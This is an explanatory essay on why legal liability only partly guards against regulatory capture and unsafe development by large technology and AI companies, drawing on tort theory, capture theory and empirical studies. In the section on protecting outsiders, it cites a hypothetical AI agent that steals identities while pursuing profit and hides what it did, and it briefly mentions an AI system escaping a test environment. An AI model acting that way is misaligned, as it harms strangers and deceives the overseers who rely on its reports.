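# Why legal liability does not fully protect against regulatory capture and unsafe development by large technology companies

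## Liability, safety regulation and regulatory capture: the basic terms

Legal liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused to somebody else. A liability regime is the set of rules that decides who must pay after harm has happened, and how much. Under safety regulation, a public body sets standards, issues licences or sends inspectors before anyone gets hurt. Most countries use both, and scholars have long argued over how to divide the work between them. Part of that argument concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. Lawsuits look like a natural fallback when a regulator has been captured, since an injured person can go to court regardless of the agency's position. Whether that fallback is strong enough against the largest technology companies depends on how liability and regulation each work, and on who initiates them.

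### How a civil claim works

Suppose a company sells a phone app that switches electric heaters on and off. The company sends out a faulty update, and the app stops turning heaters off. A heater that runs all night sets fire to a customer's house, and the fire spreads next door. The neighbour, who never bought the app, suffers burns and loses her home. She wants the company to pay for the harm, which comes to $1 million.

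Her claim falls under tort law, the rules on remedies for wrongful harm. In the United States, this is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case. The usual claim is negligence, meaning carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), she must ordinarily prove four things. The first is that the company owed her a duty, here to take reasonable care not to injure people nearby. The second is that it breached that duty, perhaps by skipping a test that any careful developer would have run. The third is that the breach caused the fire, meaning that the fire would not have happened without it and that the company could reasonably have foreseen such a result. The fourth is that she suffered damage of a kind that the law recognises.

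Negligence law generally covers physical harm such as burns or a ruined house, but often not purely financial loss, which matters a good deal for software. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. He argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that existing negligence doctrine would leave the consumer without a claim against the developer or anyone else, because it imposes a duty to avoid economic loss only in narrow circumstances.

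A claimant who proves all four elements can recover compensatory damages, which aim to return her to the position she was in before the harm. A court may add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Statutes and the Constitution can limit both kinds of damages.

Software companies do lose such cases. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who had used social media since childhood (Fortune, 2026). The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Both companies had appealed by July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

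Tort law compensates victims, deters carelessness and punishes wrongdoers. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thinks the case for it must rest largely on deterrence. In *Liability for accidents* (2008), he cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and the parties' time for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply, so if lawsuits made nobody more careful, it would be better to replace them with insurance. It is therefore fair to judge a liability regime by what companies do to prevent harm as well as by what victims collect afterwards.

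### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for the harm it causes only if it took too little care. Strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. In the simplest case, both rules lead the company to take the same precautions.

Let *x* be what the company spends on testing, *p(x)* the chance of a fire, which falls as testing increases, and *h* the harm if a fire occurs. The best level of testing for everyone together is the one that makes *x* + *p(x)h* as small as possible. Say the heater company has three options, with *h* at $1 million:

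| Spending on testing | Chance of fire | Testing plus average harm (the company's cost under strict liability) | The company's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | 3% | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| $60,000 | 2% | $80,000 | $60,000 |

The middle option is best for society. Spending less is unsafe development, which means building or releasing a product with fewer precautions than the risk to other people would justify. Under strict liability, a company bears the full amount in the third column, so it picks the middle option out of self-interest. Under negligence, if the courts set the required level of care at $20,000 of testing, a company pays for fires only if it has spent less than that, so it again picks the middle option.

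Strict liability and negligence differ in who bears the risk that remains after sensible testing. In this example, that risk is a 3% chance of fire, with an expected loss of $30,000. Strict liability puts the loss on the company, while negligence leaves it with the neighbour. Under negligence, the company pays only for testing, so it will put the app into more homes than it would if it also paid for the remaining fires. Shavell describes this as a problem of activity levels. It arises because courts usually consider how carefully a company acted, and seldom how much of the activity it should have undertaken. The same problem arises for any conduct that is hard to include in a standard of care, and Shavell's own example is research and development.

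Under negligence, the court also has to work out how much testing was worth doing and how much the company did, and mistakes on either point can lead companies to take too much or too little care. In Shavell's model, a court applying strict liability need only observe the harm.

Under strict product liability, the neighbour need not show carelessness, but she must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The app that cannot turn a heater off is plainly defective, but in the United States she would have difficulty showing that it is a "product". Many courts have limited strict liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs, and have treated software as a service or a vehicle for ideas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). Some courts now disagree. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned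 a chatbot and an underage user, a federal district court treated the chatbot as a product for claims based on design defects, such as a lack of age checks, but dismissed the parts of the product claim based on what the chatbot had said. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers under existing law.

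The European Union has chosen strict liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, and the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise. However, a company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter more for a new kind of AI system than for a heater switch.

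### Payment after harm and rules before it

A regulator might instead require every app that controls a heating appliance to pass a shut-off test before release. A company that skipped the test would break the rule even if no fire occurred. Liability, by contrast, influences the company through what it expects a fire to cost. In Shavell's comparison, the better method for a given danger depends largely on who has the information about the risk and whether the company could afford to pay for the harm.

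Different people also enforce liability and safety regulation. Under liability, the injured person usually has to sue, and a court decides the case. The neighbour must realise that the app caused the fire, find a lawyer and think the case worth bringing. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can also sue. Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and many of these statutes also cover unfair practices. The Congressional Research Service describes attorneys general as the primary enforcers of these statutes, though many also give consumers a private right of action, which is the right to sue on their own behalf. Patients have used such statutes to challenge health insurers that allegedly let software refuse their claims.

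Government agencies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, handle safety regulation. An agency writes rules, decides when to apply them, and has wide freedom not to act. For example, the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules against some wearable products that it considers low-risk. Such choices can be sensible, but they are hard for outsiders to see. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, argues in the 2012 symposium paper *Corralling Capture* that capture is a greater worry in individual enforcement decisions than in rulemaking, where the law requires public notice and invites comment.

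The most advanced AI systems have faced little regulation of this kind that could be captured. Ramakrishnan calls American rules on developing and releasing these systems "anemic", treats tort law as the main way of governing them for now, and thinks there is an urgent need for a strong system of rules that apply before harm occurs.

### Stigler's theory of regulatory capture

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) challenged the assumption, then held by many economists, that governments regulate to protect the public. "As a rule," Stigler wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which shapes it for its own benefit. The state has a power to coerce people that companies lack. It can also grant subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products and fix prices. Companies want these things, and politicians need votes, money and campaign help, so each can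 offer the other something in exchange.

Voters put up with such regulation because each of them loses too little to make fighting it worthwhile. Stigler's example was the limit on oil imports, which by his figures cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, or about $25 each for roughly 200 million people. Anyone who wanted to fight the quotas had to learn how they worked, find out how their representative had voted and persuade a great many others to care. They would save the same $25 if somebody else did this work. For the oil industry, the quotas were worth as much as $2.5 billion in cash. A politician who opposed them could therefore expect little gratitude from voters and a challenger well funded by the industry.

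The underlying idea came from the economist Mancur Olson, who explained in 1965 that large groups organise badly because each member shares in a victory whether or not they helped to win it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit Stigler with applying this kind of reasoning to regulation. Companies are also tempted to let others pay for lobbying. Stigler admitted that he had no full theory of how they overcome this temptation, and only conjectured that industries with fewer, larger companies can put more into lobbying.

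His evidence was weaker than his argument. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. This suggests that the railways influenced the limits. Across the states, weight limits were also looser where railway journeys were longer and trucks threatened the railways less. But Carrigan and Coglianese cite an objection from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter: states with long railway journeys may simply have had fewer people, and heavy trucks are less dangerous on empty roads. A legislature that cared only for the public might have set the same limits. In the decade after he wrote, Congress and the agencies also opened airlines and trucking to competition, contrary to what the theory would suggest. The imbalance of stakes is a good reason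 to expect industry to put pressure on regulators, but it doesn't show how often that pressure succeeds.

Stigler wrote mainly about prices and barriers to competition, and he never used the phrase "regulatory capture". On safety, a company will often want a weaker rule or none. The same imbalance applies, since each heater company would save the cost of the shut-off test, while each neighbour would face a slightly higher chance of a fire she has no reason to think about. Carpenter and the historian David Moss count such weakening as capture too. Wallach quotes their definition in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their 2014 book. In essence, regulatory capture is the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, by that industry's own efforts. Carpenter and Moss concede that probably no single case meets the definition without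 controversy.

### Two different aims

People who recommend lawsuits as an answer to capture may have either of two aims. One is to stop the heater companies from persuading the agency to drop its shut-off test. The other is to keep the neighbour's house from burning down even if the agency drops the test.

Liability has little direct effect on the agency. Stigler thought that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and to reward commissioners for something other than serving the industry. The neighbour's $1 million award does neither. She sued over a fire, the company pays the money, and the officials who dropped the test keep their posts. At most, the award makes capture less attractive, because a company that must pay for fires gains less from escaping the test. Liability can do much more to improve the company's own precautions. If the company expects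 to pay for fires, it will spend the $20,000 on testing with or without a rule.

An honest agency does not guarantee a safe product, either. The Minerals Management Service oversaw American offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and there was good evidence that some of its staff took bribes and improper gifts. But Christopher Carrigan, whose study Wallach summarises, found that the agency put energy production first with broad public support. If Carrigan is right, honest officials might have opened much the same waters to drilling.

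## The argument that lawsuits can make up for a captured regulator

*Senate Hearing 118-037* records that in May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, doubted that such an agency would stay independent. Agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", he said, and he asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed that Congress give anyone harmed by AI a private right of action and allow class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together.

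Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing, reprints the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026). He told Hawley that the law had gaps and that lawsuits could take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful by itself, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for a hundred billion dollars. They disagreed about whether lawsuits could do the work of a new agency, but agreed about the risk of capture. Marcus himself warned the senators that a new agency might burden small companies and otherwise change nothing.

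### What liability offers that rules do not

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI, thinks liability should be the main way to govern AI. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that it works even while people disagree about the risk, encourages the best precautions instead of just reasonable ones, and protects people who never dealt with the company.

Disagreement about risk is a serious problem for anyone who writes rules about AI, since some researchers expect a catastrophe soon and others think such fears are overblown. Suppose an agency puts the chance of a fire from an untested heater app at 10%, while the company puts it at 1%. The agency has to win that argument before it can justify a rule. Under liability, the company can act on its own estimate and pays if the estimate is wrong, so nobody has to win the argument first. Weil adds that developers know more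 about their systems than officials do, and that a company that pays for harm has a reason to use what it knows.

The drawback is that the company most confident in its models' safety will take the fewest precautions. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that liability may leave development to companies that wrongly believe their models are safe. They want rules that require some precautions regardless of what a company believes.

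Weil's point about the best precautions is an argument for strict liability, based on the problem of activity levels that Shavell described. If the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have done. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used the standard safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. The law already applies strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, because these activities are "abnormally dangerous". In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants courts to put the most advanced AI in this category. He also wants punitive damages after near misses, in which a system does modest harm but could easily have caused a disaster, though he accepts that liability has limits even then.

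Ramakrishnan thinks that Weil underrates negligence. A court can find that a company was careless to do something at all, and he cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. If a chatbot encouraged a child's suicide, he doubts that a jury would excuse the developer on the grounds that nobody could have predicted it. The reach of negligence law matters because American courts may well refuse to go as far as Weil would like. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects them to reject strict liability for AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity also requires that the activity be uncommon. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in Factkeepers'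 *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that lawyers could meet this test for a system that escaped from a company's closed test environment. They would find it harder to meet for a chatbot that millions of people use.

Liability has its clearest advantage over the market in protecting outsiders. Customers who dislike a risky app can switch to another, but the app can also harm people who were never customers and so have no business to withdraw. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill for such victims. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals strangers' identities and hides what it has done. At present the victims must prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed that the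 agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

### Why courts might be harder to capture

These advantages depend largely on courts being harder to capture than agencies, and Van der Merwe and his co-authors think they probably are. A company that wants a weaker safety rule has one agency to influence, whereas each of the fifty states has its own tort law and judges. Jurors serve for a single case, so they have no career in the courts for an industry to reward. They add that the tort system is not immune, since a rich company may be able to influence the law in many states at once, and industry groups have long campaigned for statutes that restrict lawsuits.

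Injured people also have a motive that officials lack. An inspector who overlooks a dangerous product usually loses nothing, but the neighbour wants her $1 million, and so does a lawyer who works for a share of the award. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that with Washington in gridlock such firms can act almost like "private attorneys general". In Stigler's account, industry wins because each voter has only a few dollars at stake. A seriously injured person has much more at stake. But when a company does $25 of harm to each of a million people, nobody has much reason to sue alone, and industry regains its advantage unless the victims can join in a class action.

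Lawsuits can also bring out facts. Before an American trial, each side can use discovery to demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that lawsuits have helped trigger car recalls, and studies in which harm to a company's reputation deterred it more than the damages it paid. He also notes that claimants are already looking hard for evidence of carelessness at AI companies. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week to release a chatbot ahead of a rival. If claimants prove such things in public, an agency will find it harder to keep ignoring them.

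But companies can anticipate discovery. If a jury might see an internal study of a product's dangers, the company's safest course may be not to commission it. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling in AI, where society depends on developers to find out what their systems might do. Most claims also settle, so much of the evidence never reaches a public trial.

### Rules that companies can game

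The case for liability is stronger if the rules it would stand in for are poor. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is true of the European Union's AI Act, based on a draft. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems and requires much less of the rest.

The draft required the data behind a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The paper argues that no real dataset could meet this standard. Nobody can tell whether data are free of errors without already knowing the truth, and data that were accurate last year become outdated as the world changes. The draft also relied on human overseers, but an AI system produces far more results than people can check, the worst mistakes are often rare, and a person may react too late to stop one.

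The paper favours penalties for harmful outcomes over detailed rules, which it warns may encourage companies to "game the system". It divides liability according to who could have prevented the harm. For example, if a car park uses AI to read number plates and the country redesigns its plates, the developer should have to update the system. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park should bear the loss. If a chatbot keeps learning from its users, the developer and the company that offers it to the public should be jointly responsible for any harm from manipulated data. The developer should also be unable to use its contracts to make customers responsible for correcting unlawful results.

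Kretschmer and his co-authors' criticism is relevant to capture, although they do not write about it. If no dataset is ever "complete", somebody has to decide what counts as complete enough, and the industry will try to influence that decision. But their objections apply to vague or impossible requirements, and many safety rules are neither. For example, a heater app either passes a shut-off test or fails it. They accept that society may want to ban some uses of AI outright. They also warn that a heavy burden on developers could favour larger companies, which can bear legal risk more easily.

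### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on lawsuits when a regulator has failed can be set out as follows:

1. Harm from unsafe development becomes a claim that someone can bring and win.
2. The company expects to pay enough to change its choices.
3. Courts fail independently of regulators.
4. The companies do not control the liability rules.
5. All this holds for the largest companies too.

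If all five are true, a company has good reason to take proper precautions even after it has captured its regulator.

Premise 1 requires more than access to a court. Before a victim can prove the elements of a claim, she has to know that she was harmed and trace the harm to a company. Some people manage this under existing law. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers for themselves. But someone who loses her bank password to a thief may never learn that the thief used AI. R Street, an American think tank that is generally wary of lawsuits, notes that arbitration clauses keep many consumer disputes out of court and that judges have grown less willing to hear claims about intangible harms, such as damage to a reputation from an algorithm's mistake.

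Premise 2 holds only if the company's expected liability exceeds what it would save by being careless. Expected liability is the damages a company would owe, multiplied by the chance that it will have to pay them. If the heater company skips its $20,000 test and pays for every fire, its expected liability is $100,000, so it will run the test. If it pays for only one fire in five, its expected liability falls to $20,000, which is the cost of the test. If it pays for any fewer, a company that cares only about money will skip the test. Lawsuits can therefore deter carelessness even when many claims fail, but only up to that point.

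Whether lawsuits provide a second line of defence depends on Premise 3. Suppose an agency fails to stop three unsafe products in ten, and lawsuits fail to deter three in ten. If the failures are unrelated, about 9% of unsafe products get past both. If whatever causes the agency to fail also causes lawsuits to fail, 30% get past both and lawsuits add no protection. Agencies and lawsuits have failed together before, as they did over DuPont's chemical PFOA.

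The failures could be related in several ways. Courts often look to safety rules and industry practice when they decide what reasonable care means, so a captured agency that sets a weak standard can also weaken a negligence claim. Judges and juries rely on expert witnesses, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading AI researchers have close ties to the companies. Delay may matter too. The *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in 2023, had produced more than 1,300 court filings and orders by May 2026 and was still far from a decision (Wilf-Townsend, 2026, *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*). Meanwhile the AI industry had grown so large that, in Wilf-Townsend's view, judges would hesitate to rule against the way it trains its models. His evidence comes mainly from copyright, where one ruling could threaten the whole business.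 A single injury claim seldom poses that threat, although a precedent that allowed thousands of them might.

Premise 4 can hold even if companies have some influence over the law, but it fails if they can get the rules changed once lawsuits begin to harm them. A state legislature or Congress can override judges' decisions, cap damages or bar a type of claim. A company that can persuade Congress to do this therefore doesn't need to capture the courts of all fifty states.

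Premise 5 is needed because the argument has to work for the companies most able to capture a regulator. Lawsuits that keep small developers careful don't make up for a captured regulator if the largest developers treat damages as a running cost. Size helps the argument in one way, because a large company can pay an award that would bankrupt a small one. But a large company can also afford better lawyers and more lobbying.

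### Whether liability would deter too much

All five premises concern whether liability is strong enough, but some critics worry that it would be too strong. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) discusses Colorado's AI Act, which imposed a duty to avoid discrimination on organisations that use AI to help decide about jobs, loans or housing. An applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the decision came from a manager, a spreadsheet or an algorithm. Lyons argues that if only the algorithm brings extra legal risk, employers will keep relying on managers, even though an algorithm is easier to test and correct. Large companies can afford the audits, lawyers and insurance, but start-ups and charities often can't. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, observes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* that software has mostly escaped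 tort liability. He fears more broadly that liability could bring software's dynamism "to a dramatic halt".

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for code that most people would put to good use but a criminal could use to harm someone. Under strict liability, the developer compensates the criminal's victims but receives only a small part of the benefit to everyone else, so it may refuse the request from all users. Weil would address the general problem by subsidizing useful AI, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse this request. A court that applies negligence, by contrast, can take the benefits of the code into account.

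Weil thinks the danger is overstated. He argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still want to build it even if they have to pay for the harm it causes, and that society should want to slow down a product that doesn't earn enough to cover that harm. This argument is persuasive when customers pay for most of a product's benefits, but less so when the benefits spread to people who pay nothing.

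The objection bears more on what form liability should take than on whether to have it. Lyons wants courts to apply the ordinary law of negligence, fraud and discrimination to AI, so he accepts that companies should pay for the harm they cause. Some of what he opposes, such as compulsory audits, is safety regulation rather than liability. But companies that want protection from lawsuits can make the same argument to a legislature whether or not it is sound, which gives some reason to doubt premise 4.

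### The weak claim and the strong claim

Even if all five premises hold, they support only the weak claim that liability limits the damage from capture, not the strong claim that it prevents capture.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors defend the weak claim. They call tort law an "additional bulwark" against industry influence, and say they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. The weak claim can be true to a degree. It requires each premise to hold often enough that companies take some precautions they would otherwise have skipped. The more often the premises hold, the less harm a captured agency does.

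The strong claim needs more support, because an agency that still exists can be captured. Suppose the heater company expects to pay for only one fire in ten. Skipping the test saves it $20,000 and adds $10,000 in expected liability, so it gains $10,000 if the agency drops the rule. If it expected to pay for every fire, it would run the test anyway and gain nothing from the rule being dropped. Companies therefore gain the most from capturing an agency when lawsuits are weak, which is also when the public most needs the agency.

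Even if liability worked perfectly, companies would still have other reasons to win over a regulator. An agency that issues licences can keep out competitors, which was the kind of favour that most interested Stigler. Its approval can also help a company in court. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, compliance with safety rules normally counts as evidence of reasonable care without settling the case, but some people argue that it should be a partial or complete defence. If a legislature agreed, a company that captured its regulator would also find its lawsuits much easier to win, so the threat of liability would make capture more valuable.

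Hawley's original proposal avoids this difficulty because it creates no new agency to capture. But no official would check a product before its release, and the industry could try to influence Congress instead, which would write the law creating the right to sue. In a September 2026 interview, the investor Joe Lonsdale called for AI liability and attacked regulation. Another investor, David Sacks, circulated the interview. Marcus replied that aviation has both liability and regulation and needs both. He noted that Hawley also supported both by then.

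## When expected damages are too small to change a company's choice

Suppose an AI company can spend $50 million on a precaution that would remove a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm. The precaution prevents $100 million of harm on average, twice its cost, so it is worth taking. Whether the company takes it depends on how much it could pay in damages and how likely a court is to hold it liable.

| Most the company can pay | Chance that a court holds it liable | Expected liability without the precaution | The company's cheaper choice |
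|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | $100 million | Take the precaution |
| $6 billion | 100% | $60 million | Take the precaution |
| $10 billion | 70% | $70 million | Take the precaution |
| $6 billion | 70% | $42 million | Skip it |

A company that can pay at most $6 billion in damages still takes the precaution, and so does one that can pay in full but escapes liability three times in ten. When both limits apply to the same company, their effects multiply, and it saves $8 million by skipping the precaution. Premises 1 and 2 can therefore each seem sound enough when considered separately but fail when considered together.

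The example favors liability because the precaution costs only half of what it saves. If the precaution cost $80 million, it would still be worth taking, but either weakness alone would make the company skip it. A company that cannot pay in full also has little reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose a $10 million emergency plan would limit the harm to $7 billion. The plan would spare the public $30 million in harm on average, but a company with $6 billion would lose everything with or without it.

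### When liability suits a danger better than regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation better suits a given danger: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability often has an advantage over regulation because the people creating a risk know more about it than officials do. Someone cutting down a tree can judge how likely it is to fall on the neighbour's garage, which no official can know. Officials may know more when assessing a risk takes medical or ecological expertise. Liability also tends to cost less to run, since courts act only after someone suffers harm, while inspectors have to visit safe factories as well as dangerous ones.

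Regulation has an advantage over liability when a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes or may escape a lawsuit. A nuclear accident, or a popular drug with bad side effects, could cost more than the company owns. A company may escape a lawsuit because nobody can tell whether its chemicals caused a cancer, because the illness takes decades to appear, or because each of its many victims suffers too little harm to sue. A rule that requires a precaution avoids these problems if officials enforce it.

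There are strong reasons to use both liability and regulation for advanced AI. Developers know their own systems best, which favors liability, but they could do more harm than they could pay for, which favors regulation.

### Why using both usually works better

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) works out how to combine the two. Companies in the model differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how this varies across companies and has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a company of average danger, so it demands too much of safer companies and too little of more dangerous ones.

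Under liability, each company chooses its own spending on care, *x*, to make this sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

As before, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. The new terms are *q*, the chance that somebody sues, and *y*, the company's assets. The company pays *h* or *y*, whichever is smaller. More dangerous companies take more care, as they should, but only until *h* reaches *y*, because any harm beyond that point costs them nothing.

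If companies face both a standard and liability, the standard sets a minimum and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. The regulator can then set a lower standard, which spares the safer companies some needless expense. Shavell illustrates this with companies whose potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. Without liability, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care.

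| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard alongside liability | Companies for which the standard matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

In the bottom row, liability is so weak that no company does more than the standard requires, so lawsuits add nothing. If every victim sued and every company could pay, liability alone would produce the right amount of care and the standard would be unnecessary. Between these extremes, it is best to use both the standard and liability, and Shavell places many real dangers in this middle range.

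This model assumes that the regulator is honest but lacks information. Shavell mentions interest groups only as one reason why actual laws may differ from the theory. But we can use his figures to estimate what would happen if an industry persuaded the regulator to drop the standard in the bottom row. Companies would then spend between about $62 and $80 on care, depending on how much harm they could do. The chance of an accident would rise from about 1 in 5,500 to 1 in 3,000 for the most dangerous companies and to 1 in 500 for the least dangerous. With neither a standard nor liability, companies would spend nothing on care, and an accident would be certain.

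Liability that adds nothing while a standard is enforced can therefore be valuable once the standard is gone. It preserves so much safety here because care costs little and companies can add it gradually. In the $10 billion example, the company must take the whole precaution or none of it, so liability that falls $8 million short preserves no safety.

### Companies that cannot pay in full

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, even if it has billions in the bank. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such a person will take too little care, and may also take up an activity that is not worth its risks. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

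Voluntary insurance won't solve the problem, because people whose assets fall furthest short of the harm they could cause have the least reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

The problem is less severe under negligence, where a careful company owes nothing, than under strict liability. The heater company's $20,000 test cuts the chance of a $1 million fire from 10% to 3%. Under strict liability, the test reduces the company's chance of losing its assets by seven percentage points, so it is worth buying only if the company has more than about $286,000 in assets. Under negligence, the test removes the whole 10% chance of having to pay, so it is worth buying for any company with more than $200,000. This counts somewhat against Weil's preference for strict liability. But negligence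 requires the victim to prove carelessness, and every claim that fails for lack of proof weakens the incentive.

### What happened when Texas made oil companies post bonds

An oil company is supposed to plug a well that has stopped producing, because an open well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. A small company can instead pump out the last of the oil, go bankrupt and leave the well to the state. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the operator doesn't. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that the price of the bond depended on whether the company could pay for environmental damage and how safely it had operated.

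Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment. Each company became subject to the rule when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state's regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when the rule would apply. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of companies with and without bonds in the same month, and look for sudden changes in the industry as the rule took effect.

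The share of companies leaving the industry rose by about five percentage points that year, from a base of roughly 10%. Nearly all the extra departures were among smaller companies. The number of wells that departing companies abandoned fell from about 0.08 to about 0.025 for each lease they operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

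The evidence on abandoned wells is especially persuasive, because the change was sharp and came almost entirely from the smaller companies, as the theory predicts. The blowout figures are less certain, since Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies and had to use statewide totals. The largest fifth of companies hardly changed, presumably because they could already pay for the damage they might do. If so, a bond would make little difference to a technology company that can pay for ordinary accidents, but it could matter for a disaster whose damages would exceed the company's assets.

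Solvent companies can also avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operator in a typical year, and the less valuable ones tended to pass to smaller companies. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. Some of these sales make economic sense, since a small company with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer. But the bond rule did not end the problem in Texas, which had more than 12,000 orphaned wells in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch. The research group IEEFA puts the cost of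 plugging one at $55,629, up from $23,807 in 2016.

### How parent companies avoid their subsidiaries' debts

A large company can also put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary. Under limited liability, shareholders, including parent companies, normally lose no more than they invested. If the subsidiary causes more damage than it can pay for, the parent can usually let it fail.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured how this protection affects pollution. Under the US Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Some federal appeals courts used to make a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to control it. Other courts already held parents liable in fewer circumstances. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court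 ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had itself run the polluting facility. The ruling gave parents new protection where courts had applied the broader test and changed little elsewhere.

Akey and Appel compared factories in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling, using data on 6,953 parent companies. They compared factories that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Where parents gained protection, toxic emissions to the ground rose by 5–9% over the next five years relative to the other factories. These factories also made 15–17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to reduce pollution. Production and employment hardly changed, so the factories seem to have polluted more for the same output. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already short of money, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter.

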